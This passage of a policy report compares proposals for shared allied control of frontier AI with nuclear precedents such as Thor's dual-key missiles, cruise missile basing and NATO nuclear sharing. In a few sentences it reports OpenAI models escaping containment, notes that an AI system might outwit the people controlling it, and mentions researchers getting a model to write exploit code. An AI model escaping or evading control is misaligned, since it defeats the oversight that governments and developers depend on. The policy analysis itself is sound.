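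This is only a partial argument for a partnership. Members would control how their own models were trained, but that would not have stopped OpenAI's from escaping. Even a weak vote on the model specification in a US-led project would at least apply to the most advanced models. A partnership struggling to catch up might also be tempted to skimp on testing. Its best way to improve safety elsewhere is probably indirect. The blueprint suggests that a responsible project could attract scarce researchers, which would push companies to behave better to keep them, and could give members more weight in international negotiations.

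### A good-enough model in reserve

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, think Europe lacks the means to compete at the frontier. They cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. They recommend "AI latency" instead, meaning the capacity to build a good-enough model quickly if Europe loses access to the best ones. The idea is based on countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the industry, expertise and plutonium to make them fairly fast.

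A coalition of willing countries would prepare in five ways:

- run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download)
- invest in shared computing power and good datasets
- keep people at home who know every stage of making a model
- use open-source systems in government, and practise switching between suppliers
- agree in advance on what counts as a crisis

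The last item is the most likely to fail. Ward-Jackson and McBride want something like NATO's Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all, because governments that argue about whether there is a crisis will lose the time their preparations were meant to save. They named sudden export restrictions as a possible trigger a month before the American order. That order may not have justified a full-scale training effort, since access was back in 18 days, probably before such an effort could have produced anything. A practised switch to another model would have been more useful.

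Latency costs much less than a partnership at the frontier, and the skills would be useful in ordinary times. It would also give Europe a fallback in negotiations, which European governments lacked when they bargained over Intelsat. But latency is less durable in AI than in nuclear weapons. Japan's plutonium would still make a bomb in twenty years, whereas a good-enough model can become inadequate within months, particularly against attackers who have a newer one. The plan also depends on others continuing to publish strong models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop once those models become dangerous enough, although nobody can recall the weights that Europe has already downloaded.

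Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, would have American allies bargain first. In Tom Reed's summary, Leicht wants them to supply computing power and other inputs to the American AI industry in return for access to its models. They would build their own models, at a cost of around $500 billion, only if the United States restricted access anyway.

### Would a trailing group control anything that matters?

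The main objection to the partnership is that its members could end up with full control of second-rate models. They could veto one another's deployments, but American and Chinese companies would still decide what the strongest systems did.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". A model somewhat behind the best would still raise productivity, strengthen members' armed forces and weaken the threat of an American cut-off. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the leaders while spending less. Even if the partnership fell short, its members would still have trained people, built data centres and collected good data.

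Elsewhere, however, the blueprint says that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from dependency and weakness. It rejects the cheaper strategy of following a few months behind the leaders, because followers earn less and have to keep paying to catch up. So the reply applies to a partnership that comes a close third, but not to one that is years behind.

How far a partnership's models can lag behind the best ones depends on their use. A tax office or a hospital could probably manage with a year-old model if nobody could switch it off. Cyber defence needs newer models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, so a partnership a year behind might face attackers with better tools.

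Governments have started to build, but on a small scale. In June the EU chose the EUROPA consortium to make an open model covering all 24 of its official languages, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. The winner gets up to 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing body, for one year, according to FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. On 2 December seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a non-profit with public computing time and 800 million euros in private commitments over five years, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at more than 1 billion euros and its start in the second quarter of 2027. The blueprint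 projects that in 2027 a leading computing cluster will cost about $10.8 billion and a single leading training run $2.8 billion.

The partners would still need American chips. The blueprint says in its notes that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-made processors, and that its plans assume continued access to them. The United States could therefore slow the partnership by refusing to sell it more chips, though it could not easily switch off those already running in Germany or France. That would still be an improvement on June, when a single letter was enough to cut off access.

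The partnership's prospects look worse if AI begins to do most AI research. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leaders to pull further ahead in that case, and they therefore argue against following behind them. The same argument applies equally to a partnership that begins in 2027 with a budget of about a tenth of the price of a leading cluster.

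## The case that these precedents do not fit AI

Both plans assume that governments can share control of AI models roughly as they have shared control of missiles, uranium plants and satellites. Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the nuclear comparison is misleading. They say that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and needs no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. They add that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't.

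They argue mainly against the proposal for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They call the system around that agency "essentially an export cartel", whose members supply nuclear materials to some countries for energy and withhold them from others that want weapons. Joint control is meant to stop partners from acting alone, which it can do even when outsiders have the same technology. The dual key on Thor, for example, did not keep missiles out of Soviet hands and was not expected to. An argument against an IAEA for AI may therefore not apply to a joint veto.

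### Too many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is still the bomb. AI is useful almost everywhere, and Kahn and Horowitz expect most of its uses to have nothing to do with weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rest on this line, which has no equivalent in AI.

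A government with a veto over a missile had one decision to consider, whether to launch it, and that decision might never come. But a veto over everything an AI model does could let a government delay work in another country's hospitals and banks, and no leading state would agree to that. If the veto covered only military uses, someone would have to separate those from all other uses.

This rules out a veto over uses, but Forethought's plan mostly avoids one, since its nine major decisions don't cover everyday use. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is also less physical than it sounds, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. But an inspector can measure whether a uranium sample contains 5 percent uranium-235 or 90 percent.

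The nearest thing AI has to a gauge is the amount of compute used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this threshold is fixed, while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Regulators also depend on developers' self-reported figures. A joint veto could survive these problems, but its members would argue constantly about which models it covered.

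Kahn and Horowitz also write that AI is not a weapon. That claim became harder to defend after researchers got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a software flaw. But Fable 5 was a product for the general public, which lends some support to their point that AI is a general-purpose technology.

### Nothing to withhold

A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from getting it. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, but Kahn and Horowitz argue that nothing in AI is. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs, and anyone can copy a finished model. Of their three points, this one most damages the case for joint control, because restricting the use of a shared model achieves little if one partner can train a similar model on its own.

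Belfield had already replied that chips are scarcer than they look. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, restricts certain goods that have both civil and nuclear uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

The figures for late 2026 still support Belfield's argument. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Frontier chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025. Kahn and Horowitz knew about this concentration and called it temporary. It may be, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* still puts China's share of the computing power installed since 2022 at only about 10 percent, including the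 chips it makes itself, compared with 72 percent for the United States.

The counter-reply about smuggling has also grown stronger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The blueprint for a mid-sized partnership put China's total at only 231,000, so its count was probably very incomplete. Epoch AI's estimate could be off by a factor of two or more, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed, but indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors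 charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers. The prosecutors called a senior manager at Nvidia its central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

How much this matters depends partly on the sceptics' third premise, that the value of AI comes in degrees. A small leak of bomb-grade uranium is a disaster because it can make a whole bomb. If the premise is right, whoever smuggles 3 percent of the world's chips gets only about 3 percent of its computing power. That is still a lot, roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, although the smuggled chips went to many different buyers.

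Smuggling is a bigger problem for a treaty with rivals than for a partnership of allies. The United States is the partner best able to build a second model outside a joint project, and it would not need to smuggle anything. Scarce chips restrain the weaker members, but they restrain the United States only if its allies control some step in the supply chain and are willing to stop deliveries.

Belfield concedes that the approach would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or distributed training advanced, and some European plans now depend on distributed training. Open-weight models are another difficulty. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap is somewhat wider in cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and Britain's AI Security Institute had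 put it at four to seven, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are not public.

If the members of a joint project voted to hold a model back, the public could probably download something comparable within a year. A British refusal to launch a Thor missile had no such time limit. A delay can still be useful, which is why Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. But a government that wants its veto to prevent something rather than delay it would need an agreement that also bound developers outside the project.

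### Value by degrees

Even one old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Kahn and Horowitz think AI is more like engines or electricity, where quality matters more than possession. A dual key suits nuclear weapons because it controls a single event, the weapon's use. With AI, a partner that cannot get consent to deploy the newest model can keep improving the previous one without any single step looking like a breach. States may also see less reason to accept a partner's veto if being slightly behind is tolerable.

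They may still have something to share. A technology whose value comes in degrees is easier to divide than a bomb, and Intelsat's members divided the use and ownership of a satellite network. The premise is a stronger argument against copying Thor than against copying Intelsat, which Kahn and Horowitz do not discuss.

They also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case AI would have a threshold after all. They regard this idea as ambiguous and unproven. Forethought's proposal is meant mainly for the case where superintelligence does give such an advantage, so on this point the two sides disagree more about the future of AI than about the history of nuclear weapons.

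If there is a threshold, governments may not notice when someone crosses it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive particles that British and American weather aircraft collected in the following days and weeks. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not believe the test had happened. Nobody has a comparable way to detect superintelligence. This is a problem for Forethought's draft treaty, because the arrival of AGI sets the deadline for replacing its interim terms. A member that liked those terms could deny that AGI had arrived, and the others would have to wait for the fallback date of 2045.

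The same essay raises a difference that Kahn and Horowitz leave out. Nuclear security depends on controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, but an AI system might itself outwit the people in charge of it. Unlike the gold in Anna and Ben's box, an AI system can try to escape, and OpenAI's models escaped their containment in July. Giving two governments a key each offers them some protection against one another, but none against a model that escapes on its own.

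### What a poor match can still teach

Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology without claiming that the two are much alike. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and followed up the reference lists of the works found. The 43 works selected were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and made recommendations.

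They fall into four problem areas. Some concern the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists such as Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret. Others concern strategy between rival powers, for example by adapting the idea of mutual assured destruction to attacks on AI data centres. A third group covers models for international institutions and agreements, and a fourth covers lessons for domestic safety rules from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

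Hatz's main finding is that many of these lessons do not depend on a close similarity between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe where AI is different. It makes radical proposals respectable, because governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. It also supplies warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of that proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946. One work in the review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Any rival could see Forethought's draft treaty, with its 52 percent for the United States, the same way.

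The review's method limits what this finding can prove. Works had to examine a nuclear case to be included, which would probably have excluded an essay like Kahn and Horowitz's that criticizes the analogy in general terms. The review therefore describes how people who already find the analogy useful apply it, but does not test whether their lessons are right. Most of its precedents are also attempts to restrain rivals or stop weapons from spreading, with much less attention to allies who own and run something together.

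Still, Hatz answers the sceptics' broadest claim. People can learn how a partner might get round a lock from a case in which partners had a lock and a motive to defeat it, even if that case does not match AI closely enough for its institutions to be copied.

### Sharing the lock itself

Several writers have proposed "permissive action links for AI". A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until the code holder unlocks it. The United States developed PALs during the Cold War and then cooperated with the Soviet Union on them, because an accidental Soviet launch would also have endangered the United States.

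In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties mattered most. For a more complex device, a general description is not enough, so the engineers have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing secrets about its own weapons.

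A lock on an AI model would be very complex. A partner that relied on it for a veto would want its own engineers to look for ways round it in both the chips and the software, and the owner would have to show them much of what it most wanted to protect. If the partner took the lock on trust instead, the owner could have a way round it that the partner didn't know about. Allies start with more trust than the rivals in Ding's cases, which is a point in favour of small groups like Forethought's nine founders, but governments that trust each other enough to share the design also have the least need for the lock.

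RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cautions, based on the PAL case, that help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and cooperate on things like risk management and incident reporting. Such cooperation would be useful, but it would not give anyone a veto.

### Where the views part

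The advocates and the sceptics disagree on six questions, and older technologies offer evidence on most of them.

- Can partners make a veto physical? Forethought wants split keys and off-switches, while Belfield expects the United States to offer consultation and nothing more. Thor's two keys are the closest historical case.
- Does custody swallow consultation? A government that holds the weights can listen to its allies and then do as it likes. NATO's members have lived with American custody of shared weapons since the 1950s.
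- Does know-how stay in? Kahn and Horowitz expect it to spread whatever anyone signs. Urenco's partners had to guard a method while they sold its product.
- Do votes bind the strongest member? Intelsat's largest member could have built a satellite system alone, much as the United States could build AGI alone.
- Can anyone lock an AI model? History is little help here. Ansari finds that the hardware controls a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that count their own operations, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to spread widely.
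- What would a veto apply to? With a missile it was the launch. With AI it could be the start of training, the alignment target, the release of a model or the copying of its weights.

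## Thor missiles: can two governments each hold a working veto?

A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch an armed Thor missile from Britain. Of all the precedents, this is the closest to Anna and Ben's bank box. The archives now show fairly well how strong each lock was and how much influence the locks gave Britain when a crisis came.

### From Bermuda to "joint decision"

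In July 1956 the American government first raised the idea of basing missiles in Britain. The Suez crisis interrupted the talks and badly damaged relations between the two countries, and Thor became a way to repair them. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed on Thor in principle at Bermuda in March 1957. But Britain's Air Ministry was sceptical and worried that buying an American missile would endanger Blue Streak, the one Britain was developing itself.

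Britain's bargaining position improved in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Americans wanted missiles in Europe quickly. At home, the Labour opposition was attacking the government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and having too little control over them. According to Twigge and Scott, the government asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The draft of January 1958 offered more than the appearance of control, setting out for the first time a procedure based on two keys.

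The last argument was over Article 5, NATO's mutual defence promise, which the Americans insisted on mentioning. Under their draft, the two governments would make any joint decision in the light of that promise. Six days before the signing, Eisenhower agreed to Macmillan's request that they decide in the light of the circumstances at the time, "having regard to" Article 5. This probably made it a little easier for London to say no, since the promise became one consideration among several.

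The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958. Under the memorandum in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own the missiles and British personnel would operate them, but launching them would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The warheads would stay in "full United States ownership, custody and control". After five years, either government could end the agreement on six months' notice.

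Two days later the Minister of Defence, Duncan Sandys, told the House of Commons that a launch would require a "joint positive decision", which governments, not military commanders, would make. He promised that the warheads would stay unarmed but would not say how the governments would consult each other in time, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament. Labour's George Brown pointed out that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own bombers.

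Officials worked out the procedure that spring. In a June report, the UK and US governments (1958) described how they might decide to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear forces based in Britain. This became the Murphy-Dean agreement, named after its two negotiators. Successive prime ministers and presidents have updated and reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement.

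### Five phases and two keys

The Royal Air Force (RAF) put the missiles in groups of three at 20 sites around four main bases. Each missile carried a warhead of 1.44 megatons, about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The first squadron became operational in June 1959 and the last in April 1960. An American detachment worked alongside the British crews. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it kept and maintained the warheads, handled American orders to release them, ran the American communications and trained the British.

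Orders reached the sites by two separate routes. American orders came from Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, through its 7th Air Division in Britain. British orders came from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. The two officers with keys therefore answered to different governments, and neither had to rely on the other to learn what his own government had decided.

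A launch took about 15 minutes. One former launch control officer described five phases to Twigge and Scott:

1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and began the countdown.
2. The shelter rolled back, the missile rose to a vertical position and the crew entered the target.
3. The crew loaded the fuel and rechecked the target data and the valves.
4. The missile switched to its own power supply, and the crew topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
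5. The officers received authenticated launch codes and turned their keys, and the engine started.

The British key began the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead. The British officer could therefore keep the missile on the ground by refusing to turn the key. If only the American refused, the missile could in principle still fly, but without an armed warhead.

The two officers turned their keys only in the last phase of the countdown, so the key system did not stop a British crew from raising a missile, fuelling it and waiting. A crew could hold the countdown at eight minutes from launch with the missile upright and empty, or at two minutes with the tanks full. After two hours at the second hold, the liquid oxygen froze some of the components and the missile needed six hours to recover.

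### Readiness against custody

The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles and fit them only when war looked likely. Custody would then have been clear, because the Americans would have kept the warheads in their own stores and the British could not have armed the missiles until the Americans brought them out. But arming the missiles this way would have been slow.

| Where the Americans kept the warheads | Time needed to make Thor ready |
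|---|---|
| In a central store at Lakenheath air base | 57 hours |
| At the four main missile bases | 24 hours |
| On the missiles | 15 minutes |

British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The missiles would have been ready more than a day too late if the warheads were kept at Lakenheath, and at about the time the attack arrived if they were kept at the main bases. The Air Ministry wanted the warheads on the missiles, and an American senator, Stuart Symington, threatened to complain to Congress about the delay. The British government hesitated, partly because lightning might strike a missile and set off the warhead, although its advisers thought the risk too remote to matter.

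Custody was a harder problem. The Pentagon had assured Congress that it would protect the warheads "separate from the carrying vehicle". But once a warhead was on a missile that British crews operated, "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys", according to the 16 May 1960 warning to Secretary of State Christian Herter, and Britain held the other key.

The decision to fit the warheads came that same month anyway. The 1958 agreement did not change, and on paper the United States still had full custody. It had previously kept the warheads in a guarded store a day or more away from the missiles, but in practice its control now depended on a key and the officer who looked after it.

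Thor's original storage plan protected the Americans because it was slow, which was also why the air force wanted to get rid of it. The same could easily happen with shared AI models. A government that wants the model ready for a sudden cyberattack will not want to collect six parts of a key first, as Forethought's plan would require, so it will press to keep the weights unlocked and loaded.

### Which veto was stronger

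The United States was by far the stronger partner, but Twigge and Scott judge the British veto to have been much more secure than the American one. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch. The rest of the crew was British, and the missile belonged to Britain. Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal.

Twigge and Scott are less sure of the American veto, and think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed the missiles on their own in a crisis. Thor never had permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States put on other nuclear weapons, though the American key normally stayed in a locked safe. In 1960 an RAF officer armed a missile by accident. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that thinking up ways round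 the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find its weaknesses rather than exploit them. Twigge and Scott found no suggestion that any British crew considered using a missile without the Americans.

The agreement gave both governments the same right to refuse a launch, but Britain had the stronger veto because its people surrounded the missile. An American would have had to take over a British site to launch without Britain, while a British crew would have had to get past only one lock and one man. In an AI project, the people on the spot would be the engineers and guards at the data centres. Belfield's partnership would put those data centres in the United States under American guard. The allies would then be in a worse position than the lone American officer at a Thor site, because they would not even have a key.

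Britain could refuse to fire the Thor missiles it owned, but it could not easily have kept them in service alone. In May 1962 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told Britain that American support for Thor would stop after October 1964. The Federation of American Scientists presents Britain's decision to retire the missiles as a response to this. Twigge and Scott give more weight to British reasons, though both accounts can be true. Thor was expensive and too vulnerable to be much use for retaliation after a Soviet attack, and the head of the air force feared that keeping it would lead to cuts in the rest of Britain's nuclear forces.

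### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. By 27 October, the British government thought the Americans might attack the island within a day or two. That morning Macmillan told the Chief of the Air Staff that he did not want to put Bomber Command on alert, although it should be ready to act if necessary. Two hours after their meeting began, Bomber Command raised its alert level. Its commander, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to 15 minutes' readiness.

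Cross did not need a minister's permission for this level of alert, and Twigge and Scott find no evidence that he exceeded his authority. He said he tried to telephone both the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command during the crisis but got no answer from either. He apparently did not consult the Americans about the Thors, though he knew the 7th Air Division would notice and report back. Scott Sagan, an American scholar who studied the alert, found no sign that senior people in Washington knew about it. Cross also had delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union in certain circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with Sandys's assurance that governments, not commanders, would decide, although Cross would still have needed the American key to launch a Thor.

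The dual key controlled only launching, so it did not apply to these preparations, which were dangerous in themselves. The day before, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told the British ambassador that "a very serious situation would arise" if the Soviets moved their missiles in Cuba into firing position or fitted them with warheads. The Thors in England had carried their warheads for two years. The United States treated the readiness of Soviet missiles as a sign of Moscow's intentions, and Moscow could have read the Thors the same way, although nobody knows whether it did.

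Meanwhile Britain had very little say in how the Americans handled the crisis. President John F. Kennedy had promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic, but the British Chiefs of Staff expected that this "might take the form of information rather than consultation". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, agreed. He reasoned that the Americans would already have decided by the time Kennedy rang, and that if Macmillan then asked for more time, Kennedy would conclude that Britain "had wanted to chicken out". Rusk had promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision, but Caccia did not count on it.

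Macmillan tried to use the missiles to gain some influence. On the Friday evening he suggested to Kennedy that Britain could immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision during negotiations, which might help the Russians save face. Kennedy promised to "put that into the machinery". His advisers did not discuss it the next day, and his national security adviser told London that the president thought it "not yet right". McNamara later called this a polite refusal. Kennedy eventually traded other missiles, secretly promising to withdraw the American Jupiters from Turkey.

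A veto over a weapon therefore gives a government much less influence than a say in how a crisis is handled. Britain could have used its key to keep every Thor out of a nuclear attack it opposed, but it could not have stopped the United States from bombing or invading Cuba. Macmillan feared that the Soviet Union would respond to an American attack by moving against Berlin. A British refusal would not have left the Americans short of weapons either, since they had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could reach the Soviet Union. The veto was worth having, but it did not cover the most important decisions of October 1962, and the Soviet Union would have had little reason to spare Britain because of it.

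A veto over a shared AI model would have the same limit if the leading member had other models of its own.

### Cruise missiles without a second key

Twenty years later, Britain turned down the option of another dual key. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 464 American cruise missiles in five European countries, unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Britain agreed to take 160, which the United States would own and operate.

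Control of these missiles would rest on an understanding that Prime Minister Clement Attlee reached with President Harry Truman in 1951 and Winston Churchill confirmed a year later. It made the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency "a matter for joint decision". Unlike the Thor agreement, which had covered the decision to launch, it mentioned only the use of bases. In a February 1983 debate (Hansard, 1983), William Rodgers, a former junior defence minister, asked whether it covered launching and arming the missiles. Peter Blaker, Minister of State for the Armed Forces, replied that no government since 1952 had been willing to go into detail.

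Blaker opposed a dual key largely because of the cost. To get one, Britain would have had to buy the missiles for hundreds of millions of pounds and find well over 1,000 extra service personnel to run them. He and Rodgers disagreed partly because they defined "dual key" differently. Rodgers wanted the prime minister's decision to travel by a separate route and take effect in the firing system, through British personnel. Blaker used the term for any arrangement in which one country owned and operated the missile and another owned the warhead, with or without physical locks, much as 10 Downing Street (1982) had in a letter about Thor. By that definition, Britain could not have a dual key without buying the missiles. Rodgers believed the Americans would agree to one without a sale. Blaker said the government had not discussed it with them because it was satisfied with the existing arrangements.

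In private, ministers gave other reasons. The top-secret minutes of a meeting between Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and four senior colleagues on 8 March 1983, the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), do not mention the cost of buying the missiles. Ministers feared that the Americans would take a request for a key as a loss of confidence, which could damage cooperation on Trident, the submarine-launched missile Britain planned to get from the United States. Italy would want a key as well. West Germany had agreed to take its own missiles only if another European country took them on similar terms, but for domestic reasons it could not accept even an indirect share in control of missiles able to hit the Soviet Union. If Britain insisted on a key, the whole NATO plan might collapse.

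Ministers also thought that a missile with two keys would deter the Soviet Union less than a missile with one. They wanted American missiles in Europe because they worried that a president with only long-range weapons based in the United States might not use them to defend Europe, for fear of retaliation against American cities. They thought asking for a key would suggest that Britain now wanted to hold the Americans back, when the missiles were meant to make sure the Americans were ready to defend their allies. A government that worries more about being abandoned by its ally than about its ally's recklessness has good reason not to ask for a veto.

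According to the minutes, ministers thought it hardly conceivable that a president would ignore the understanding. But a veto would have limited value, because a president who expected Britain to refuse would have "many alternative weapons" under sole American control.

They looked for something short of a key. One idea was to send the prime minister's consent to the base through British channels, so that no order to fire would be valid until it arrived. This would have revived Thor's two chains of command without its second lock. Another was to add RAF guards until as much as two thirds of the force protecting the missiles was British. Guards were a poor substitute for a key because they would have to step in and stop an ally, perhaps by force, while an officer with a key can prevent a launch by doing nothing.

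British officials also wanted the prime minister's agreement before the missiles left their bases. The Americans objected that a military commander could order missiles moved to protect them, and that only firing them needed a political decision. In 1962 a British commander had made the Thors ready without asking the Americans, who now wanted similar freedom to move the missiles. Thatcher's ministers decided to keep asking for a say, but to accept that NATO's supreme commander could move the missiles in an emergency.

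In May, Thatcher told Parliament that no nuclear weapon would be "fired or launched from British territory" without the prime minister's agreement. Her assurance went further than the 1952 wording. If it was accurate, Britain had a right of veto but no physical means of enforcing it. In late October, the United States invaded Grenada, a small Caribbean member of the Commonwealth, although the British government saw no overwhelming reason for the invasion. The Commons debated the cruise missiles a few days later.

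Denis Healey, a former Labour Defence Secretary who opposed the missiles altogether, said that for the first time there would be missiles on British soil that a British government could not physically stop from being fired. He argued that the United States had ignored Britain over a vague and distant threat, so it was unlikely to listen when thousands of American soldiers in Europe were in danger. He cited polls in which 73 percent of British people thought the Americans would fire the missiles against Britain's wishes, and 82 percent opposed accepting them without a dual key (Hansard, 1983). Healey wanted the control that Macmillan had had over Thor, but wrongly believed it had relied on permissive action links. The Liberal leader, David Steel, quoted McNamara's account of the 1960s understanding. "I don't conceive of it as a veto, no," McNamara had said, because the United States would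 make the final decision.

The Defence Secretary, Michael Heseltine, had opened the debate by arguing that every prime minister for 30 years had trusted the American assurances, and that Labour ministers had never asked for a key to the American bombers and submarines based in Britain. He said a British key would not prevent a cruise missile attack, because the Americans could fire from another country. He also said it would not make Britain safer, because the Soviet Union would not believe that the missiles in Britain would stay on the ground. He added that if Britain demanded physical control over American weapons, Americans might ask why Britain should be free to use its own nuclear weapons without an American key.

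Heseltine's point about firing from elsewhere is strong, and it would have applied to Thor too. It weakens the claim that a key could prevent a war, but a government could still want a key to keep its own territory out of an attack it had rejected. The appeal to 30 years of trust is weaker. No president had yet wanted to fire a weapon from Britain against a prime minister's wishes, so the assurance had never been tested in the situation for which critics wanted a key. The warning about Britain's own weapons probably mattered a good deal to ministers, who had more to lose than the Americans if each country began to demand keys from the other.

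The government won the vote by a majority of 144 (Hansard, 1983). But NZPA's *Poll shows British distrust of Reagan* reported that 94 percent wanted dual control in a *Daily Mail* survey that November. In *Interview for Daily Mail (Grenada, Cruise)*, Thatcher (1983) said of physical control, "I don't think it is necessary." She saw the missiles as a deterrent, and thought deterrence failed once people began to talk about using them. But she also said that the Americans "did not tell us anything over the weekend" before Grenada, and that the two governments needed to look again at how they consulted each other.

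The following year, members of the House of Lords asked the government to quote President Ronald Reagan's words confirming Thatcher's veto. Hansard's *cruise missiles firing control* records the reply of Lord Trefgarne, a junior defence minister. He said the government relied on understandings between the two governments rather than on any public statement, and that the exchanges about them were confidential. He added that the American administration had privately confirmed that Reagan and Thatcher understood the arrangements in the same way. Lord Jenkins of Putney replied that since neither leader would say so in public, people were bound to conclude that Thatcher claimed a veto she did not have. Trefgarne had no second key to cite as evidence, so he could only repeat the assurance.

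## NATO nuclear sharing: do allies have a say over weapons they do not own?

Britain had a key to the Thor missiles on its soil, but most of the NATO allies that have stored American nuclear weapons since the 1950s have never had one. These allies own some of the aircraft that would carry the bombs, employ the pilots and control the land around the bases. They could certainly make an unwanted nuclear attack harder, but it is less clear that they could stop one.

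### What each side provides

A government that wants to host American nuclear bombs and carry them on its own aircraft needs three layers of agreements, according to the defence blogger walberque (2026) in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*. An atomic energy agreement, which has to go to Congress, covers planning and training for the delivery of nuclear weapons but does not allow storage. Storage requires a stockpile agreement, which sets the terms for custody, security, safety and release and divides the costs. If the ally's own pilots are to carry the bombs, the two air forces sign a further agreement. Hosts had less say at the start. When the first American weapons went to Britain in 1954 and West Germany in 1955, Washington considered its existing agreements about troops abroad sufficient.

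The weapons now in Europe are B61 bombs, which fighter aircraft drop. They are stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, up to four per vault, so an allied jet may be parked directly above bombs its pilot cannot use. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Büchel in Germany, Volkel in the Netherlands and Ghedi in Italy, US Air Force munitions squadrons keep the bombs, and the host countries provide the aircraft and crews. At Aviano in Italy and Lakenheath in Britain, the United States has its own aircraft. Incirlik in Turkey has bombs but no permanent combat aircraft, because Turkey gave up the delivery role in 1995.

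Governments do not publish the number of bombs. Majnemer's 2025 article *A Nuclear Veto?* uses a 2023 estimate of about 100 in five countries. In June 2026 walberque, who also counted Britain, put the total below 200. At the peak in 1970, the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons assigned to NATO's defence.

The detailed procedure for using one of the bombs is secret, but the outline is known:

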